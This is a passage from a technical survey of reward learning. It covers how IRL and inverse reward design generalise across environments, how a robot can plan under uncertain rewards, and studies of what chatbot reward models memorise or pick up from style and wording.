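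The learner observes experts in the first two environments, which satisfy the rank condition. They would still satisfy it if the action in the second environment raised the probability of the cold room by any amount above zero, even one far below 0.01. A learner that knew both policies perfectly would see that the expert avoids the action 50.2% of the time in the cold room, and would reject the reversed reward. A learner with only demonstrations would need roughly 200,000 choices in the cold room to be fairly sure that the expert avoids the action more than half the time. Until then, the reversed reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

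In the third environment, an agent that follows the reversed reward loses about 4.81 out of a best possible total of about 16, counting the randomness bonus in both. (The paper's formula for this environment puts the choice in the warm room instead, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. The published figure matches the version in the table.)

### Measuring how different two environments are

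The ferry has the same weakness. Each set of crossings limits the two pier rewards to a line on a graph, and the true rewards lie where the lines meet. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55, the lines are almost parallel. If a small error raises the estimate of the ferry's second average from 1 to 1.1, the inferred rewards become 2 for the north pier and 0 for the south. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, the same error would change them only to 1.11 and 0.89.

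Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the angles between the two environments' sets of harmless shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless in every environment. The next smallest, θ₂, measures how well the two environments together separate one reward from another. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and it is tiny in Example 3.3.

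Their Theorem 3.10 covers a reward under which both experts come within ε of the best possible result. If an agent uses this reward in any environment with the same states and actions, then

loss ≤ ε ÷ (η × σ × sin²(θ₂ ÷ 2))

where η and σ are the same kind of constants as in Theorem 3.11. That theorem had only one expert, and its guarantee was useful only if the new environment was close to the old one. With two experts in sufficiently different environments, the new environment can be anything. At an angle of 90 degrees the squared sine is 0.5, while at 10 degrees it is about 0.008, which makes the guarantee about 66 times weaker.

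Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea on another windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls. The theorem is more useful for choosing environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, because one factor in its worst-case bound is 4¹², or about 17 million, with the usual entropy bonus, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

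### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take up people's time, so it makes sense to collect them in the environments where they are most informative. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. The learner keeps a posterior over rewards and, for each available environment, finds the policy that does best on average across that posterior. It then calculates how much this policy would lose, on average, compared with an agent that knew the true reward, and chooses the environment where this expected loss is largest.

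One test used a maze with three goals and patches of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in one maze would reveal only that goal, no matter how many there were. By moving the walls, the learner found all three goals and the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Three random mazes were not enough, partly because random walls can block every goal.

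Results on harder tasks were mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations on four simulated control tasks and tested the inferred rewards in new versions of each task, such as ones with extra walls or different gravity. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, chosen environments scored 71 in a maze and 69 on a swimming task, while randomly picked ones scored 53 on both. Random picks did slightly better on the other two tasks. Both methods beat learning from a single environment on all four tasks, although random picks did so by only one point in the maze. Directly copying the expert's actions scored 130 on the swimming task, so inferring a transferable reward had no advantage there.

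Kleine Buening and colleagues offer no guarantee that their rule finds a transferable reward, but Villin and colleagues later gave one for a similar method. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and works in two phases. In the warm-up phase, it visits each environment in turn because it doesn't yet have enough information about the reward to predict which would be informative. In the active phase, it estimates which parts of the reward the best policy depends on in each environment, and how well earlier demonstrations have determined those parts. It then picks the environment where the most important parts are still the most uncertain.

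After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any environment on the list is at most roughly proportional to

(d × d*) ÷ (n × m)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d* is a related number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The bound shrinks as 1/n, so twice as many rounds roughly halve it. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier analysis, halving the error took about four times as many demonstrations. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. A learner that simply kept rotating through the list would waste demonstrations on environments that had nothing left to teach.

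The guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds. For environments not on the list, the bound has a second term that no amount of data can reduce. This term comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the listed environments reveal, such as the weight on tolls if no listed road has a toll.

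Villin and colleagues compared several methods after 100 demonstrations on lists of ten random environments. On one kind of list, all the environments differed from one another by about the same amount. On the other, some were near duplicates and others were unlike the rest. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list:

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
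|---|---|---|
| Active phase only | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Rotation through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Having a good list of environments seems to matter more than having a good rule for choosing from it. On the evenly varied list, choosing carefully was only slightly better than rotating through the environments, and nearly all the gain came from having varied environments. On the uneven list, careful choice helped more, but even the best method did much worse than rotating did on the even list.

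The largest saving was in a test with 100 random mazes, where the active learner without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. The theorem does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary, and suggest that the active rule may start by covering the unexplored parts of the reward even without one.

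The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues regarded such mazes as useless, but in Villin and colleagues' simulations the expert wandered evenly around the open space, so the learner could infer that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. This inference relies heavily on the behavioural model. A real person in a maze with no reachable goal might stand still or give up, and the learner could mistake that for a preference for the square they stopped on.

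### Writing one reward per environment

A designer can provide the same kind of evidence by writing rewards. Engineers usually adjust a single reward until it works in all their test environments, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead have the designer write a separate reward for each environment that only has to work there. Their method treats each reward as separate evidence and multiplies the IRD likelihoods to get one posterior.

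Suppose the designer in the terrain example gets a second map. Its short route crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell, and its detour crosses six dirt cells. The designer writes reward B for this map, so the robot takes the detour. A designer who wanted A or C would almost certainly have let the robot cross the lava, so the posterior for B, the only candidate that penalises lava, rises from 45% to 99%.

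Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used sliders to set the weights, both for separate rewards and for a joint one. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied IRD to the joint rewards. This reduced the joint rewards' regret, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

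The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies on a wider range of grid maps, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, writing a reward for one map was about as hard as writing it for all of them, and with only two, both methods were easy. Ratner and colleagues also found that people were quicker to find a reward for a map if many different rewards produced the right route, but the results then transferred worse, because a reward that is one of many solutions is weak evidence about the true one.

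In these studies, the researchers showed participants the correct route and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. Outside a study, the designer also has to work out what good behaviour looks like in each environment.

### Comparing rewards that nobody would choose

Mindermann and colleagues keep the environment fixed and change what they ask the designer. In their active version of IRD, the designer repeatedly picks the best reward from a small set, and the method updates the posterior after each answer. These choices can be informative even when every option is bad. Ordinary IRD learns only which reward the designer likes best, so with ten possible rewards there are ten possible outcomes. Comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal their full ranking, which has more than 3.6 million possible outcomes.

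In the flight example, the method could offer Alice two rewards that both ignore stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 non-stop flight to either, but if she picks the second reward, the program learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

The method picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the method knew the true reward)

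The first term favours questions with unpredictable answers. The second removes questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the person has no preference, since the method would learn nothing from them. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested an earlier rule that lacks the second term and chooses demonstrations wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their grid had a "jail" square with no exit, where every action has the same result. The expert acted at random there, so the rule chose demonstrations only from the jail.

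Searching through every possible set of rewards would take too long, so Mindermann and colleagues build each question one reward at a time, each time adding the reward that most increases the expected gain. This worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. They also tried a version in which the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the method fixes the others at informative values. They tested both versions with simulated designers, on a flight-shopping task with 20 features and a navigation task with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even small random questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD. Well-chosen questions reduced regret further and often recovered the true reward completely.

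The simulated designers followed the method's behavioural model exactly, so these tests do not show how well people would answer such questions. Even unlimited answers could establish at most how the designer ranks every possible behaviour in the training environment. Unlimited demonstrations from a noisy expert already reveal that ranking, which cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by shaping or outcome redistribution. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, and suggest designing new environments to deal with this.

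### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

He and Dragan took up that idea. After the designer writes a reward, their system samples a batch of new environments and proposes the one it estimates will be most informative about the true reward. The designer revises the reward to suit that environment, and the cycle repeats. The proposed environments also tend to expose failures. An environment is informative when the rewards that still fit the evidence lead to different behaviour in it, so the current reward has a good chance of being wrong there.

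They tested the system on a simplified driving task in which a car has to reach the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the proposed environments lowered regret faster than either random environments or the most crowded ones, which might seem the hardest. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

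He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. They counted failures using seven automatic checks for events such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards that the experts designed using environments proposed by the system failed fewer of these checks in new environments than rewards based on random or crowded environments. In several of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car passed all seven checks but only just avoided hitting something, so a search using the checks alone would have missed these cases.

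The system can propose only environments its generator can produce. In the driving study, the generator varied the starting positions of cars and cones, so no proposal could include ice or a cyclist. He and Dragan write that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet after release, and that it may otherwise fail in ways nobody anticipated.

All the methods that choose an environment depend in this way on someone to supply the options. A program that rearranges Alice's dirt and grass may find layouts she would not have thought of, and some of them may expose mistakes in her grass penalty, but none will contain lava.

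## How should an agent act while several rewards remain possible?

No list of training environments covers everything, so sooner or later Alice's robot will reach lava without knowing what lava is worth. Suppose the new map has a short route over two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour over six dirt cells. After training, the robot still has three candidate rewards:

| Candidate | Posterior | Short route | Detour |
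|---|---|---|---|
| A (ignores lava) | 0.449 | −2 | −6 |
| B (penalises lava by 7) | 0.449 | −9 | −6 |
| C (ignores lava, treats grass like dirt) | 0.102 | −2 | −6 |
| Average | | −5.14 | −6 |
| Worst case | | −9 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because the expected reward is −5.14 for crossing and −6 for going round. It would go round if it instead judged each route by its worst case.

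### Averaging ignores the spread

With weighted-sum rewards, a route's average value over all the candidates equals its value under the average weights. Here those are −1 for dirt, −2.80 for grass and −3.14 for lava. The averaging robot would therefore behave in exactly the same way if it knew for certain that lava cost 3.14 per cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this discards the uncertainty that IRD worked so hard to obtain. (The equivalence assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the reward on the way.)

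Averaging takes the stakes into account. If B penalised lava by 9 instead of 7, the short route would average −6.04 and the robot would take the detour. If the posterior is right, no other rule earns more true reward on average, and with the penalty at 7, the detour earns an average of 0.86 points less per trip than the short route.

The argument for caution is that the posterior may not be reliable enough to average over, since the even split between A and B comes entirely from the prior. If the prior had favoured A by nine to one, the averaging robot would have crossed even if B penalised lava by 40. The worst-case robot would still have gone round, because it ignores how probable each candidate on its list is.

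### Two ways to plan for the worst

For the Lavaland experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of planning for the worst of the sampled rewards:

- **Whole route:** for each route, find the sampled reward that gives it the lowest total, and choose the route whose lowest total is highest.
- **Step by step:** for each cell on a route, find the sampled reward that gives that cell the lowest value, add up these values, and choose the route with the highest sum.

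Suppose a robot that has never seen lava or ice can take a short route across two dirt cells, one lava cell and one ice cell, or a detour worth −6. It has sampled two possible reward functions. Both give −1 for dirt, but one gives −7 for lava and +5 for ice, and the other gives +5 for lava and −7 for ice. The short route totals −4 under both, so the whole-route planner takes it. The step-by-step planner uses the lower reward for each cell, which is −7 for both lava and ice, so it scores the short route at −16 including the dirt and takes the detour.

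In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because the robot had only a sample of the posterior. A whole-route planner needs a single sampled reward that penalises every kind of terrain, while a step-by-step planner can use a different sample for each terrain. For example, suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward has an independent 10% chance of penalising each of them. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every terrain has at least one sample penalising it, but only a 5% chance that at least one sample penalises all three.

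Step-by-step planning is also easier to compute. It gives every cell a fixed value, so an ordinary planner can handle it. If the agent instead uses the worst reward for a whole route, each cell's value depends on the rest of the route. But step-by-step planning can assume a combination of values that none of the sampled rewards contains. For example, if ice is good whenever lava is bad, the detour is a mistake.

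### The worst case depends on the zero point

Adding the same amount to every route's reward doesn't change which route is best under any one candidate, and it doesn't affect averaging either. But it can reverse a worst-case choice if the amount differs between candidates. This happens whenever an engineer moves the zero point of the features. In the terrain example, the robot could measure each route relative to the detour or relative to the short route:

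| How the robot measures reward | Short route, worst case | Detour, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −9 | −6 | Detour |
| Relative to the detour | −3 | 0 | Detour |
| Relative to the short route | 0 | −4 | Short route |

In the last row, the short route scores zero by definition, and the detour scores −4 because A and C consider it a waste of four points. The cautious robot then drives over the lava. In general, an option that serves as the zero point wins unless some other option beats it under every candidate. The zero point of a sensor reading is usually arbitrary, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a more meaningful reference. They tried three:

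- **The starting state.** The robot gives its starting state a value of zero under every candidate. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, it stays where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** The robot compares each route with the average features of its own behaviour in training, so by default it tries to do something similar. In the terrain example it crossed six dirt cells in training, which is the same as the detour.
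- **The other available routes.** For each candidate, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all routes. This roughly corrects for how much reward the map offers under that candidate.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports that using the training behaviour as the reference point worked best in its tests. It suggests that this was because the training and test maps were so similar that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and that the right choice probably depends on the situation. In the terrain example, using other routes as the reference would lead a whole-route planner into the lava, because the worst case is −3.05 for the short route and −4.02 for the detour.

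A better-known rule, minimax regret, would give a similar result. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses it to plan with a partly known reward. For each candidate reward, the agent calculates how much each policy would lose compared with the best policy under that candidate, then chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The zero point no longer matters, because each loss is a difference between two policies under the same candidate. In the terrain example, the short route loses at most 3 (if B is true) and the detour at most 4 (if A or C is true), so the robot crosses the lava. Minimax regret guards against missed opportunities as well as harm, so it is not always what a designer wants when asking for a cautious robot.

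*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) found a similar effect with demonstrations. On a small grid of white and red cells, a demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells only. The learner then had to reach the exit from a corner that the demonstration didn't cover. When it planned for the worst total reward, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When it used the same posterior but planned for the worst result relative to the demonstrator, it avoided red completely.

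### What caution costs

A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

With a wide enough posterior, the agent may do nothing. If every way out of a room crosses an unfamiliar carpet and staying put has zero reward, one sampled reward that heavily penalises carpet is enough to keep the agent in the room. Minimax regret has a different problem when the candidate rewards are unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions in which, whatever the agent does, some feasible reward makes another choice better by an arbitrarily large amount. Every policy then has an infinite worst-case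 loss, so minimax regret gives no basis for choosing between them. Worst-case methods therefore need a bound on rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it is unclear what bias a particular bound introduces.

Brown and colleagues propose a compromise between averaging and the worst case. They score a policy by

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (average value over the worst cases)

The worst cases are a fixed share of the posterior, such as the worst 10%, and their average is called conditional value at risk. The designer sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. In the terrain example, the worst 10% of outcomes for the short route all come from B, so the robot crosses the lava only if λ is above about 0.78. If B had a probability of 4%, the worst 10% would average −4.8, and the robot would cross even at λ = 0. Unlikely candidates therefore can't rule out an action on their own, which helps when they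 are absurd but is dangerous when the prior has wrongly made them unlikely.

They tried this on the problem of when to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate settings gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to tasks with continuous states and actions.

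### A grid with one unknown square

An agent can also penalise uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this on a small grid where the learner knows the reward of every square except one. The single demonstration it sees is consistent with the unknown square being either worth crossing or worth avoiding. In the bottom right corner, the learner must choose between the shortest way to the goal, which goes up through that square, and a longer way that starts to the left.

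Under the average reward, going up is worth 8.0 and going left 5.2, so the agent goes up and cuts through. When it plans for the average minus two standard deviations, the value of going up falls to 2.7, so the agent goes left and around. The demonstration doesn't determine how many standard deviations to subtract. Subtracting only one would leave going up at about 5.35, still slightly more than going left.

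Bajgar and colleagues also measured the effect of caution on 100 random grids with 64 squares each, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 squares. They compared three ways of approximating the posterior: ValueWalk, which is slow but accurate, their own faster method QVIRL, and an older fast method called AVRIL. For each, one policy maximised the average reward and a cautious one maximised the average over the worst tenth of the posterior. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy under the true reward. ValueWalk's posterior supplies the worst tenth for every method:

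| Method | True reward, averaging | True reward, cautious | Worst tenth, averaging | Worst tenth, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With the two better posteriors, caution made little difference to the worst tenth, and with QVIRL it lowered true reward by about four points. Caution helped most with AVRIL, whose posterior was so overconfident that its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. It seems to have been most useful where the posterior was least reliable, although AVRIL still remained far behind the other two.

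The policy that was best under the true reward scored only −4.1 on the worst tenth because it crossed squares that the demonstrations had left uncertain. Those squares were in fact fine, but a learner that has seen only a few demonstrations can't tell, so the best behaviour can look reckless to it.

### Best case, worst case and average case

Lazzati and Metelli sort methods for using a reward in a new environment into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits and act as if it were true, which works if the guess is right. Most standard IRL algorithms belong here, and so does a robot that takes Alice's written reward literally. Worst-case methods minimise the maximum regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior. They consider the average case a reasonable compromise between the other two, but it depends heavily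 on the prior.

Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual prior, which treats every reward value between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some behaviour over others. For example, suppose a person in a café can either stay or walk to a park, where there are two things to do and from which nobody returns. The person has four possible policies, because a policy specifies both whether to leave the café and what to do in the park. A neutral prior would give each policy a probability of 25%.

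If the person hardly discounts the future, staying in the café is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the park. With three independent random rewards, that happens a third of the time. The two policies that stay in the café therefore each have a prior probability of about 17%, and the two that leave have about 33% each, so the person is more likely to leave than stay even before any behaviour is observed.

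This may not be a flaw, because a place with more to do is more likely to contain something good. Lazzati and Metelli want a prior without that assumption. They replace the limit on rewards with limits on the total reward a person can expect and on how much worse each action is than the best one. With suitable limits, every policy the expert might show gets the same weight. This holds in the environment where the demonstrations took place but may not hold in others.

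Minimising the average loss again amounts to planning with an average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. The centroid has a simple formula under each of the three common behavioural models. For example, if the expert always takes the best action, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state they visited and 0 to any other action there. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action.

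The 1-or-0 reward is the one paired with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, and the logarithm is the reward that Fu and colleagues tried to avoid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the logarithm has transferred badly, but argue that the centroid minimises the average error when the learner has no other information. In their simulations, on a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow controls were reversed after training, the agent mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions.

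Averaging over all the rewards consistent with a person's behaviour produces a reward for repeating that behaviour. This is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else, but it offers little protection against lava. In states the expert never visited, Lazzati and Metelli's estimate for the always-optimal expert gives every action the same value, so the reward doesn't distinguish a lava cell from any other unfamiliar cell. The method also works only in environments small enough to list every state.

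### When to ask instead

The robot could also ask Alice about the lava. If her answer settled which candidate was right, the robot would take the short route under A or C and the detour under B, for an expected value of −3.80. That is 1.35 points better than averaging and 2.20 better than always going round. An averaging robot should therefore ask if doing so lowers its reward by less than 1.35 points, which is slightly more than the penalty for crossing one dirt cell. If the robot makes the same trip every day, a single answer saves it four points on every unnecessary detour it would otherwise take.

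A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. Alice could also tell it whether grass is worse than dirt, but neither route crosses grass, so the answer wouldn't help on this trip unless it also revealed something about lava. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli suggest a way to test whether the agent needs more feedback without using probabilities. The agent calculates the smallest worst-case loss it can guarantee, which on this map is 3 points if it must commit to one of the two routes. If that is more than the designer can accept, no plan can give an acceptable guarantee, and the agent needs more feedback. If no more is available, the designer has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

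The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. It falls from 1.35 points to 0.64 if Alice gives the right answer about lava only 80% of the time. Alice also has to understand the question. In the harder Lavaland set-ups, a candidate reward is a list of 50 weights, which no designer could judge by eye, but Alice could compare two routes drawn on a map.

The robot must also notice that its candidates disagree before it reaches the lava. If a classifier has already labelled the lava as "target", every candidate may assign the cell a high reward, and the robot will have no reason to ask. Finally, someone has to be available to answer while the robot can still wait safely. A vacuum cleaner can stop at the edge of an unfamiliar floor for an hour, but a car that detects an unknown object on the road ahead has to slow down or change lanes first and ask later.

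## What do reward models pick up from preference data that fails on new data?

Like IRL and IRD, the reward model behind a chatbot infers a hidden reward from a limited set of human choices, and it shares some of their ambiguity. Training only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the scores of all responses to one prompt would not change any predicted choice.

Reward models differ from IRD mainly in model size and output. An IRD robot might infer four weights, while a reward model can have a billion or more parameters. The reward model may be trained on tens of thousands of choices by hundreds of people, on subjects from recipes to politics. Training usually produces a single reward function instead of a posterior, so every response gets one definite score, however unfamiliar it is.

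### Measuring memorisation

Some of what a reward model learns is a general rule, and some applies only to individual training examples. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair of responses that a rater compared, it is

memorisation = (average probability of the rater's choice when the pair was in the training data) − (average probability when it was not)

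Suppose models trained on a pair give the rater's choice a probability of 90%, and models not trained on it give 85%. The difference is only 5 points, so a general rule must cover the pair. If the second group gives only 20%, the difference is 70 points, and the models in the first group must have learned that pair individually. A small difference can also mean that both groups did badly, so Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at each group's average.

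They drew 25 random subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. All of one person's choices were either in or out together, so a model could not learn someone's taste from their other choices. The study used two datasets:

- **PRISM** has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated each response from 1 to 100. The responses came from 21 different language models.
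- **Community Alignment** has about 137,000 pairs in the part the study used, from 770 people in India and the United States. They chose the best of four responses, all written by the same language model.

Verhoeven and colleagues started each reward model from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. To study memorisation, they deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although results on held-out pairs were best after one. By the end, accuracy on held-out pairs had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Their models therefore probably memorised more than a reward model that stops training at the best point. A smaller version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues do not draw conclusions about models with more than ten billion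 parameters.

To find out which pairs the models memorised, they described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They added what the datasets recorded about the raters and the source of each response. They then used a small neural network to predict memorisation from these features, and a standard method to divide each prediction among the features, which gives an average contribution for each group of features. The contributions below are useful only for comparison with one another.

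This kind of regression shows which features correlate with memorisation, but not which ones the reward model uses. If a popular language model also writes long answers, the regression may misjudge how much of the correlation is due to the author and how much to the length. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. Some of the remaining variation is probably chance, because only five models held out each pair.

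### Features that coincide with quality

Many of the failures come from features that coincided with quality in the training data. Tien and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 as causal confusion, which means rewarding something that accompanies good behaviour instead of what makes it good. The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head was one of their experiments. They found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the situation can all make the problem worse, and preference data for chatbots often has all three.

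Length is an obvious example, since better answers often contain more and so are longer. On PRISM, features of length and complexity contributed 0.36 to the models' performance on held-out pairs but only 0.15 on training pairs. The pattern was the same on Community Alignment, at 0.20 on held-out pairs and 0.10 on training pairs. The models tended to score the longer response higher on unfamiliar pairs. When the rater had chosen the shorter response, the models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

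Similarly, the models easily generalised to pairs where the rater preferred an answer that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise pairs where the rater preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues also searched for patterns without relying on their list of features. In the PRISM pairs that the models had memorised most, the preferred response was often very short, sometimes a single word.

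The strongest predictor of memorisation on PRISM was which language model had written each response. It contributed 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the next strongest predictor. The reward models' inputs did not include the language models' names, but each language model has its own style. When Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 language models by average reward, the order closely matched the raters' ranking.

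An author's style helps a reward model predict which answer is better, because a language model that usually writes the better answer has probably done so again. Style is misleading when a usually good author makes a mistake. The reward models did much worse on pairs with such mistakes if they had not trained on those pairs. An ordinary held-out test can miss this weakness, because its responses come from the same 21 authors and style usually predicts the better answer. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out all the responses from some language models, or all the data from some groups of users, instead.

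### When wording coincides with meaning

Words can also coincide with meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they calculate the reward. An explicit reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and then takes a weighted sum of them. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that a language model gives to responses:

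reward = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a fixed scaling factor. This reward is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, starting from the same four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they almost always preferred disagreement.

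This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one. When training makes one word of agreement more likely, its synonyms lose some probability, and when it makes a word of disagreement less likely, that word's synonyms gain some. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for one-word responses and fixed hidden representations, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of words that were not in the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains.

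The two kinds of model had the same training data, which was consistent with both a reward for agreement and a reward for particular words. The formula for the reward determined which one the model learned. The formula therefore acted like a prior, although an engineer who chooses DPO for convenience may not think of it as one.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. One set trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and the other on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical answers. The table shows average accuracy:

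| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different set of mathematical answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
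| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject did not. They did ten points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so they do not always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues leave open why they did better in that case.

Another proposed explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models was that they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. The implicit models picked out the correct route in 99.3% of test comparisons, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route.

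### Reducing the weight of style

If a reward model relies on style, one possible repair is to give less weight to the pairs that encourage it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the preferred response in each pair using fixed rules, which change its formatting, padding or stock phrases and are meant to preserve its content. This tests the reliance on style more directly than a regression does, because only the style is supposed to change.

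During training, the method measures how far the rewriting moves the gap between the two responses' rewards, and adds a penalty if the ranking reverses. The result is the pair's sensitivity, which determines how much the pair counts:

weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

A pair with a sensitivity of 0.3 has a weight of 0.7, and no pair falls below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, and tested them on RM-Bench. On the benchmark's hardest questions, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance. Three publicly available reward models scored between 46.6% and 54.9% on the same questions.

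The gains were smaller on RM-Bench as a whole, where the two models improved by 4.1 and 2.0 points. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the larger model improved by only 0.1 points.

The weights also have to change during training. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training began, accuracy on the hardest questions fell to 38.5%, lower than with no repair. They explain that the model has not yet learned its shortcuts at that point, so measuring sensitivity then identifies the wrong pairs.

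The method can find only the shortcuts that its rewriting rules cover, and it checks only the preferred response. Reducing the weight of some pairs adds no new evidence, so the data must also contain other pairs that separate style from quality. If a rater chose an answer because it was clearly laid out, the method may discount a real preference.

### Noise and disagreement

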